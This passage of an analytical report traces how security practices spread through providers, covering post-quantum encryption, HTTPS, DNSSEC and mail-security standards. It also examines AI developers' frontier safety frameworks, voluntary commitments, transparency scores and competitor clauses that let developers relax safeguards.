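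For mail, a model using only the host had an AUC of 0.994. A model using only the sector had an AUC of 0.156, which is worse than chance, probably because the test kept all organisations sharing a mail server in the same group. With an ordinary random split, the sector model's AUC was 0.699.

The counts for individual companies show why the host predicts so much.

| Company | Websites with post-quantum support | Mail services with post-quantum support |
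|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 1,247 of 1,312 | 0 of 10 |
| Amazon | 228 of 606 | 0 of 5 |
| Microsoft | 4 of 261 | 0 of 1,714 |
| Google | 12 of 176 | 242 of 242 |
| Fastly | 78 of 81 | Not listed |
| Mimecast | Not listed | 0 of 650 |
| Proofpoint | Not listed | 0 of 368 |

All 242 of Google's mail customers had support, and none of Microsoft's 1,714 did. Careful organisations may prefer certain hosts, which would make those hosts look more influential than they are, but customers' preferences can hardly explain so complete a difference.

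Google's row also shows that a host can't always upgrade its customers' encryption. Google runs the mail servers for its email customers, so it can upgrade them all. Many of its web customers probably rent computers from Google and run their own server software, in which case Google can't change the encryption for them. Cloudflare and Fastly can change it for their customers because they sit between the visitor and the customer's server and handle the visitor's encrypted connection themselves.

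Because hosts make most of these decisions, a count of protected websites is weak evidence of what the organisations themselves have done. Government bodies had the highest web support of any sector, at 56%, but only two had support for both web and mail. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to find all their uses of vulnerable encryption and plan their migration by 2028, but an organisation could have a fully upgraded website without having started either task.

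The study took the first 500 eligible records for most sectors instead of a random sample, covered a single day, and couldn't always identify the host correctly. None of these limits is likely to have produced differences as large as those between Google and Microsoft.

### The more concentrated market had less protection

In the UK results, support was higher in the less concentrated market, although provider defaults might be expected to spread fastest where the fewest companies serve the most customers. Loizou and Ghadafi measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of each company's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Mail hosting scored 2,797 and web hosting 1,378, yet web hosting had about seven times the rate of support.

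The index for mail looks somewhat inflated. The published customer counts give a value close to it only if all 739 organisations with unrecognised mail hosts count as customers of one company. Treating those hosts as many small firms lowers the index to about 2,400, still far above the index for web hosting.

Concentration made the largest firm's choice more important. Microsoft, the largest mail provider, served 44% of the mail services in the study but had not switched on post-quantum support. If it had done so for all of them, the share of mail services with support would have risen from 6.4% to 51%, overtaking the web. Cloudflare could undo most of the web's progress by changing one setting, because without its customers the number of supporting websites would fall from 1,788 to 541, or 13% of those reached.

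### Certificates for whole hosting companies

Hosts had already shown how quickly they could move websites to HTTPS when Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that helped it spread, opened in 2015. Most owners of small websites rent space on a shared server, where the hosting company controls encryption. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) examined why these companies had held back. They had to buy certificates, train staff to install them and remember to renew each one, all for a service with thin profit margins. Some could also earn more by offering encryption only in their expensive packages.

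Free certificates and automatic renewal removed most of that expense and work. By September 2016, 4.4 million domains had a Let's Encrypt certificate in a given month, and three companies hosted 47% of them. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, had 22%, the French host OVH had 19% and the online shop platform Shopify had 6%. Decisions by these three companies thus brought certificates to about two million domains. In January of that year, when the total was under a million, Automattic accounted for 63.5%.

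Bulk issuance also reached websites whose owners might never have acted. *No domain left behind* (2016), a paper from the same research, found that many Dutch domains with new certificates were several years old. About 70% of all certified domains were still renewing after their first certificate.

Owners and small hosts also obtained certificates. About 14,000 organisations hosted at least one certified domain, and 12,000 of them hosted 50 or fewer such domains. But the first year's certificates covered only about 2% of known domains, and Manousis and colleagues found that many of the early ones were not used.

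### DNSSEC depends on several people doing their part

No service like Let's Encrypt or Cloudflare handles DNSSEC for most of the world's domains. The owner of a signed domain usually has to submit the key's fingerprint to the registry through a registrar, the company that sold them the name. If the owner changes the key and forgets to update the fingerprint, the domain can become unreachable for anyone whose internet provider checks signatures.

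Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report*, found that this process often breaks down. In the spring of 2021, they got usable answers from 227 million domains. About 15.2 million had at least one of the three records DNSSEC needs, but only 9.4 million, or 4.1% of the total, had all three. Of those 9.4 million, 98.1% passed a full check.

Most of the failures were missing fingerprints. About 5.7 million domains published keys or signatures but no fingerprint. They are an unusually clear case of formal adoption, because their owners or hosts had done much of the work but visitors got no protection. Another 112,648 had a fingerprint but lacked a key or signatures, which made them unreachable through any server that checks. Under .com, 4.9 million domains were signed incorrectly and 3.1 million correctly.

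By then, signing was nearly complete in the layer above, the top-level domains such as .com and .nl. In July 2021, 1,372 of 1,498 had signatures and a fingerprint in the root of the domain name system. *Mind the Gap* (2025), in a count updated in September 2026, found a fingerprint for 1,350 of 1,438. ICANN, which coordinates the system, requires operators of newer generic top-level domains to sign them but has no such rule for the owners of individual domains.

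Checking DNSSEC signatures has spread much further than creating them. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), 36% of lookups worldwide went through servers that check signatures in 2025, while 7% of domains were signed and linked to their registry. *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (Jantzen and Thomassen, 2025) puts the share of signed and linked domains at 8% overall and 18% among the thousand most popular.

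The difference follows from who has to act. An internet provider can switch on DNSSEC checking for all its customers. *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*, from the .nl registry SIDN, reports that the Dutch provider KPN did so in 2020. Its rival VodafoneZiggo still hadn't in December 2022, when about 60% of Dutch users had checking. Rates in other countries ranged from 95% in Finland to 10% in Britain, and individual users had almost no influence on them.

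A lookup server can appear to check signatures without rejecting bad ones. In May 2026 *Mind the Gap* scanned publicly accessible lookup servers and tested each with a correctly signed name and a wrongly signed one. It counted 62,618 servers as checking signatures because they accepted the first and rejected the second. Another 3,769 would have met a looser definition, but they accepted both names and so would not have stopped a forgery.

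### Where registries paid for signatures

A few national registries got around half of their domains signed with DNSSEC, while .com stayed near 2%. The table's 2016 figures come from *Over 50% of .CZ domains now signed with DNSSEC!* (York, 2016), the 2021 figures from Bayer and colleagues, and the later ones from SIDN and the Czech registry, CZ.NIC. Bayer and colleagues had only a sample of the domains under most national endings, so small changes between columns may not be real.

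| Ending | December 2016 | Spring 2021 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| .cz (Czech Republic) | Just over 50% | 59% | 66%, November 2026 |
| .se (Sweden) | 51% | 55% | Over 50%, August 2022 |
| .nl (Netherlands) | 45% | 51% | Nearly 60%, December 2022 |
| .no (Norway) | 58% | 49% | Over 50%, August 2022 |
| .sk (Slovakia) | Not given | 48% | Not given |
| .com | Not given | 2.4% | Not given |

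The Czech, Swedish, Dutch and Norwegian registries all gave registrars a financial reason to sign domains, and several also offered technical help. Bayer and colleagues call price incentives the main driver. The contrast with .com supports this, but the registries that paid were also the ones that cared most about DNSSEC. The Dutch and Czech registries, SIDN and CZ.NIC, helped develop DNSSEC software, and their governments backed the protocol. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much the discounts would have achieved alone.

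The payments worked because they went to registrars rather than individual domain owners. A discount of a few cents wouldn't persuade a plumber to learn about cryptographic keys, but a registrar with 300,000 domains can automate the work once and collect the discount on every domain. The payments were also cheap. SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard yields great results* reports just over 1.5 million euros in incentive payments in 2018, when 3.1 million .nl domains had DNSSEC. SIDN therefore paid at most about 50 cents per signed domain, since the total also covered incentives for email security and other standards.

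SIDN also changed its incentive and now pays it to registrars only for domains signed with secure, modern algorithms, according to SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics*.

Even so, growth in DNSSEC adoption under .nl slowed to one or two percentage points a year in the four years to December 2022. By then, SIDN was scaling back its DNSSEC payment. It planned to require registrars to sign a minimum share of their domains to receive any of its incentives, so those that ignored DNSSEC would also lose payments for other standards.

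The Czech figures suggest that adoption can resume after stalling. The share of .cz domains signed with DNSSEC barely changed for four years, then rose by 7.3 percentage points in 2025, to 66.8%. CZ.NIC links the increase to emphasizing DNSSEC more in its certification programme for registrars. The number of signed domains continued to grow, but the total grew faster, and by November 2026 the share had slipped to about 66%.

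DNSSEC use still varies widely among registrars under the same registry. According to CZ.NIC, in November 2026 the largest registrar, WEDOS, had DNSSEC on 75% of its .cz domains, and the second largest, INTERNET-CZ, had it on 63%. The share was 30% at Gransy, 4% at Key-Systems and 92% at Thinline. Whether a Czech domain has DNSSEC thus depends largely on the owner's choice of registrar, much as post-quantum encryption depends on the choice of host. WEDOS and INTERNET-CZ together manage 44% of all .cz domains, so if both reached Thinline's level, the national share would rise by about ten percentage points.

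Other registrars have made signing easier, though not necessarily the default. Bayer and colleagues found that OVH offered one-click DNSSEC for free, while GoDaddy charged for it. Denmark went further and had its registry ensure that every .dk registrar supported DNSSEC.

The remaining technical work is to automate routine maintenance so that owners don't have to do it. Newer standards let a domain's DNS host publish a signed notice of the domain's new key, which the registry or registrar can find and use to update the fingerprint automatically. In August 2026 ICANN's security advisory committee, SSAC, recommended this as an industry best practice in *DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Record Automation*. It could prevent many of the missing fingerprints that Bayer and colleagues found, provided that registries and registrars, which are far fewer than domain owners, adopt it.

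### Why browsers never required DNSSEC

Browser makers forced certificate authorities to log their certificates and pushed websites to encrypt, but no major browser requires DNSSEC to load a page. One obstacle is low adoption. Google waited until about half of page loads used HTTPS before labelling the rest. Only about 7% of domains are signed, so a similar label for DNSSEC would appear on most websites.

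A browser also gains less from DNSSEC once a site uses HTTPS. If an attacker forges a DNS answer and sends a bank's customer to the wrong machine, the browser shows a full-page warning unless that machine has a valid certificate for the bank's name. DNSSEC would add protection against an attacker who uses forged DNS answers to trick a certificate authority into issuing a certificate, but Certificate Transparency gives the bank a chance to notice it.

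DANE, a 2012 standard, could have given browser makers a stronger reason to support DNSSEC. It lets a domain owner publish a fingerprint of the site's certificate or key in DNS, and DNSSEC ensures that nobody has altered it. In some versions, the owner no longer needs a certificate authority. But according to *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024), fewer than 1,000 domains used DANE in 2015, and it still hadn't spread in browsers by 2020.

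DANE would also have moved power away from browser makers. Google can stop trusting a careless certificate authority because the authority's customers can go to another. But every .com domain depends on the same registry, so no browser maker could stop trusting it without cutting off .com. This is a sound reason for browser makers to prefer certificate authorities, though it may not have been the deciding one.

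### DANE and MTA-STS: two ways to protect mail between servers

DANE has been used more in email, where certificates alone don't secure delivery. When one mail server contacts another, the receiving server can offer encryption through a command called STARTTLS. An attacker between them can delete the offer, and the sending server will then usually deliver the message unencrypted. Many sending servers also accept any certificate, including an impostor's. The sending server needs a trustworthy way to learn in advance that it should require encryption and which certificate to expect.

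With DANE, the receiver publishes details of its mail server's certificate in DNS and protects them with DNSSEC. A sender that supports DANE looks them up and refuses to deliver if the server doesn't offer encryption with a matching certificate. With the rival standard, MTA-STS, the receiver puts its policy in a file on an HTTPS website, and its mail server must have a valid certificate from an ordinary certificate authority. The sender stores the policy for a set period. MTA-STS works without DNSSEC, but an attacker who blocks the sender's first attempt to fetch the policy can keep the protection from starting.

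MTA-STS and DANE each rely on infrastructure that their backers already had. Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Comcast and Yahoo's then parent company wrote MTA-STS, which became a standard in 2018. These companies already used HTTPS everywhere and could adopt MTA-STS without waiting for DNSSEC. DANE's supporters include the registries that had spent years getting domains signed with DNSSEC, which DANE requires. SIDN made DANE a condition for one of its incentive payments to registrars. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Microsoft later added DANE to its hosted email.

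Having two standards reduces the benefit of adopting only one. A domain that publishes only a DANE record gets no benefit when the sender checks only MTA-STS, and vice versa. Large providers can support both, but a small operator has to choose one or do the work twice.

Here too, a few hosts account for most of the adoption. At the end of 2025, CZ.NIC counted 785,453 different mail servers named in the records of .cz domains. Only 1,121 of them, or 0.14%, had a DANE record, but those servers handled mail for 12% of all .cz domains. The number of protected domains rose early in the year, then growth slowed. CZ.NIC thinks this may be because domains moved to a registrar that doesn't support DANE. Their owners may well not have known that they had lost the protection.

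DANE records also need upkeep. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* cites earlier research that often found records that no longer matched the server's certificate or that relied on faulty DNSSEC. A sender that checks DANE will refuse to deliver to such a server, so a mistake can stop the owner from receiving mail.

### When one company's error or refusal affects everyone

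On the evening of 5 May 2026, a mistake at DENIC, the registry for .de, made large parts of the German internet unreachable. There are about 17.9 million .de domains, according to *DNSSEC claims another registry victim* (Murphy, 2026). The mistake happened during a routine change of signing keys. According to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026), its software should have created one new pair of keys and copied it to three secure devices, but it created a different pair on each device and published only one of the public keys. As a result, about two-thirds of the new signatures were invalid.

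DENIC had tested the software, and outside auditors had examined the signing system. But the test environment had only one secure device, and the fault appears only when there are several. Three monitoring tools detected the invalid signatures after they went live, but DENIC didn't process the alerts correctly, so nobody stepped in quickly.

The outage also hit domains that had never used DNSSEC. When a domain is unsigned, the registry provides a signed statement that it has no fingerprint for that domain, which stops an attacker from pretending that a signed domain is unsigned. These statements were invalid during the outage, so lookup servers that checked signatures had to reject the answers. Users whose providers didn't check signatures noticed no disruption. Bayer and colleagues had found only 1.8% of .de domains correctly signed in 2021, so nearly all of the affected owners probably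 got no benefit from DNSSEC.

Large lookup services limited the damage by switching the protection off. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's public service, 1.1.1.1, kept giving out answers it had stored before the fault. At 22:17 UTC, almost three hours after the trouble began, Cloudflare stopped checking signatures for .de altogether, which exposed its users to forged .de answers until DENIC had fixed the problem. Cloudflare judged that everyone would prefer an unchecked answer to none, which is hard to dispute for a short and publicly confirmed failure. However, one company can suspend DNSSEC protection for a country's domains within minutes for everyone who uses its service.

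An error like DENIC's is visible, and the company responsible has a strong reason to fix it. A host that doesn't offer a protection causes no outage. None of the 1,714 UK organisations with Microsoft mail servers could have turned on post-quantum encryption in their settings if Microsoft's servers didn't support it. They could move their mailboxes to Google or put another company's server in front of Microsoft's, but few would go to that trouble when they can't see that the protection is missing.

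## How safety frameworks spread among AI developers

Each AI developer has to adopt a safety practice for itself, whereas a web host can turn on encryption for a million customers. The practice with the clearest record so far is the frontier safety framework, a published plan for testing the most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025.

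A framework consists mainly of promises about what the developer will do if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards even during development.

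Safety frameworks protect the public as well as a developer's customers. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most victims would never have dealt with the model's developer, but the developer alone pays for the tests and for any delay to a release. A developer formally adopts a framework by publishing it, but adoption becomes effective only when the developer runs the tests and holds back a model that fails them.

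METR divides the frameworks into nine elements. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nine frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven promise tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, although a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. By METR's lists, six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates.

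### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks too, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text of the promise, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), set the next AI summit, in France, as the deadline. Each company was to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that point, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

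*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates every public version of the frameworks. The South Korean company Naver published its framework in June 2024, and Magic, a developer of coding models, published one in July. No other company published one for the next seven months. Then seven companies published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia.

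Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Minimax, Inflection AI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a plan for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

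The total was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu completed the collection. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published by June, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI issued in July, but Zhu's count does not include it.

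Adoption among the signatories reached 60% in February 2025 and stayed there for at least nineteen months. Developers kept revising their frameworks, but of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, three-quarters weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

None of the twelve developers that have published frameworks is Chinese, which matters more when AI is measured by use than by spending. In the figures quoted earlier, Chinese developers received most of what American businesses spent on open models. If their models handled a similar share of the text processed with open models, about a sixth of all the text those businesses processed with AI went through models whose developers have no published framework.

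### The White House commitments

Before the Seoul promise, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated audio and images.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

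The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. One passage of the paper gives that average as 22.9%, but this can't be right because, with eleven companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a commitment without getting credit for it. This is especially likely for commitments to secure model weights, since describing the defences could help thieves. But at least one company passed each indicator on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Other scores overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content partly because those with no audio or image models passed automatically. The average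 was 84% among the eight that had such models.

All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. This fits the expectation that protections spread more slowly when their benefits are shared, although companies' public documents may also cover their products more fully than their dealings with officials.

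Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Commitments should name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.
- They should suit the company's place in the industry. Several signatories that promised to protect model weights largely don't develop models.
- They should let the public check. For example, companies could report what they had done six months after signing.

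The Seoul commitments partly met the third recommendation, because they required a public document by a known date, so anyone could see who had missed it. The White House commitments had no such requirement. Wang and colleagues also have no scores from before July 2023, so their results can't show whether signing changed what the companies did.

### What the published frameworks commit developers to

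Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each document a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with higher scores for wording such as "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored the sections on risk governance, another scored the rest, and two colleagues then reviewed all the scores.

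Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median company | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
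| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Most frameworks did not mention an executive in charge of risk, although Anthropic scored 75% for describing a similar role. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Developers can borrow such arrangements from other industries without waiting for new research. For risk analysis, copying other developers would raise a company's score only to 39%, because none of them has a good method. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

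Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an aspirational standard, drawn from industries with decades of practice, so the low scores don't mean that a typical developer does a fifth of what safety requires. Comparisons between companies are more informative, although the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The scores also cover only what developers promise in the documents, and developers may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

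### Why transparency scores rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures more broadly how much developers disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. Its average score out of 100 rose from 37 to 58, then fell to about 41. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes changes in method that make the three scores hard to compare.

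| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Substantially revised | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 40.69 |

The rise in 2024 partly reflected new disclosure, as companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this information was easy to disclose, such as confirmation that they did not use human labour to create training data.

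The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because new questions and new companies, including xAI with a score of 14, both affected the average. Six companies that the index had also scored in 2024 all lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. The new companies therefore can't be the only cause of the fall, but the new questions may have lowered these six scores too. Stronger evidence that some developers became more secretive is that they stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. This secrecy probably explains only part of the 17-point fall in the average.

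Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The changes since 2023 fit this explanation. Meta and OpenAI have dropped from near the top, and Amazon has climbed out of the bottom group.

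Other evidence fits less well. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in the same middle group, although neither belongs to the Forum. Anthropic left the researchers to find its information, even though companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. A company worried about a low score would probably have sent a report. The same five companies, along with Microsoft, had the highest White House scores, so the five don't settle for middling scores on every measure.

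The risks of disclosure may explain more. A company can describe its safety tests and bug bounties without helping its rivals much. The Transparency Index also covers training data and computing power, and competitors would like to have that information and copyright holders could use it in court. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for this information. That supports half of Wan and colleagues' explanation, since companies seem to disclose more when they gain from it. The scores don't show whether the other companies would disclose even less if they didn't fear a low rank.

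### What made developers publish

The dates and scores of the twelve frameworks allow a rough test of the possible causes. The table combines Zhu's dates, Stelling and colleagues' scores, and Wang and colleagues' list of Forum members at the end of 2024.

| Developer | First framework | Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | 33% |
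| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | 20% |
| Naver | June 2024 | No | 10% |
| Magic | July 2024 | No | 11% |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | 21% |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | No | 24% |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Yes | 18% |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | No | 16% |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | No | 8% |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | No | 16% |

Imitation probably helped at the start. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks months before the Seoul summit, and later frameworks resemble theirs. For example, Anthropic and Microsoft both define a weapons threshold by whether a model could help someone with a scientific or technical education. But METR has also written sample frameworks, so developers may have worked from shared templates instead of copying each other. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit,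 which suggests that the summit mattered to the company even before it signed.

The evidence of an effect is strongest for the Paris deadline. Seven companies published frameworks within fifteen days, after seven months in which none had. Some of them might have published later anyway, so the deadline may have changed only when they published. The deadline also could not be enforced. Google could reject mail from senders that ignored its rules, but the British and South Korean governments had nothing to withhold from a company that broke its promise. No other signatory published a framework after the deadline passed.

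The deadline also did not ensure that the documents fulfilled the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, concluded that month that most of the original sixteen signatories had not kept every part of it. Its examples included Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the seven frameworks from February 2025 average 17%. The five earlier ones average 22%, which is higher only because of Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores. Many companies responded to a request for a document by publishing one that committed them to little, as happened with p=none in email.

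Members of the Frontier Model Forum did better than non-members on most measures. All six members published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Members' frameworks scored 24% on average and the others' scored 14%. On the White House commitments, members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for non-members. However, the members include some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford more safety staff. Microsoft helped found the Forum in July 2023 but didn't publish its framework until nineteen months later, in the same two weeks as four non-members. Membership doesn't seem to have made it publish sooner, though the Forum's technical guidance may have improved what members wrote.

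In the White House scores, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Six of the first seven were Forum members by the time of the scoring, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Inflection is only one small company, but its score suggests that being large or in the Forum mattered more than the enthusiasm shown by signing early.

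Publication dates can't show how much employees pressed for a framework inside these companies. The effect of public pressure is easier to see and has been uneven. Stelling and colleagues cite research that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and the 2024 Transparency Index did lead companies to disclose new information. But Mistral still has no published framework in Zhu's collection, even though METR, The Midas Project, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute have all pointed out that it broke its Seoul promise.

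No law required the first frameworks, so law can't explain why developers adopted them. When California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to publish frameworks, its text, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), described them as an existing "industry best practice". Developers may have acted partly in anticipation of law in February 2025, because the European Union had passed its AI Act the year before. Law's effect on revisions is clearer. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI replaced its framework on 30 December, two days before the California law took effect.

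Neither document added a developer to the count, and a legal duty doesn't necessarily lead to a public framework. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may have an unpublished framework that regulators can read.

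## Competitor clauses, new laws and the White House Accord

Developers that write their own safety frameworks can also change them. Some have included a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safety commitment if rivals do not keep a similar one.

These clauses show how a baseline can fall. Suppose one developer releases a poorly safeguarded model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A second developer relaxes its own strict safeguards, concluding that they now prevent little harm because anyone they stop can use the first model instead. A third developer can then cite both rivals to justify relaxing its own. Each decision may be reasonable given the one before it, but developers can now do business normally with weaker safeguards.

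### What the developers wrote

The most explicit competitor clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards against that danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, but a single developer without such a rule would allow the others to lower theirs to just above its level.

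Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes rivals' conduct among several considerations in ordinary release decisions, rather than in a separate competitor clause. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. To protect model weights, matching the security of comparable models can be enough, whereas OpenAI has to do better than its rival.

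Meta's first framework, from February 2025, included a similar comparison in its definition of danger. A model reached the most serious threshold only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's model could therefore fall back below the threshold.

Anthropic changed its approach most, in version 3.0 of its policy. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that it had the safeguards a model required, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". A footnote did allow it to lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, instead separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally",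 meaning the industry-wide recommendations. It promises to follow or approach them in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay if it has to.
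- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. They also do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most. In April 2026 the company added a much weaker commitment, that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That sentence is still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

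Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and under some conditions an outside reviewer must comment on the report in public. Anthropic also says it will keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever other companies do. Outsiders can therefore learn more about the risks from Anthropic's models than before, but they have less assurance that the company will stop if those risks are too high.

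### The companies' reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem because the public's safety depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind likewise argues that some safeguards reduce society's risk effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

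Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said the promise to pause created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a commitment that is very hard to keep can distort the tests that decide whether it applies, so a milder one might lead to more honest testing.

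Critics replied that the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on rivals. When OpenAI announced its clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements". Gallagher, who draws on The Midas Project's monitoring of AI companies, recalls a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate the cost.

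Anthropic and its critics agree on more than their argument suggests. Gallagher writes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and Anthropic's own explanation is close to this. They disagree about what a company should do until a rule covers everyone. Anthropic thinks it can do more good by staying at the frontier and arguing for regulation. Its critics think that each retreat makes the next one easier and leaves lawmakers with weaker practices to copy. The concern about lawmakers has some basis, since GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

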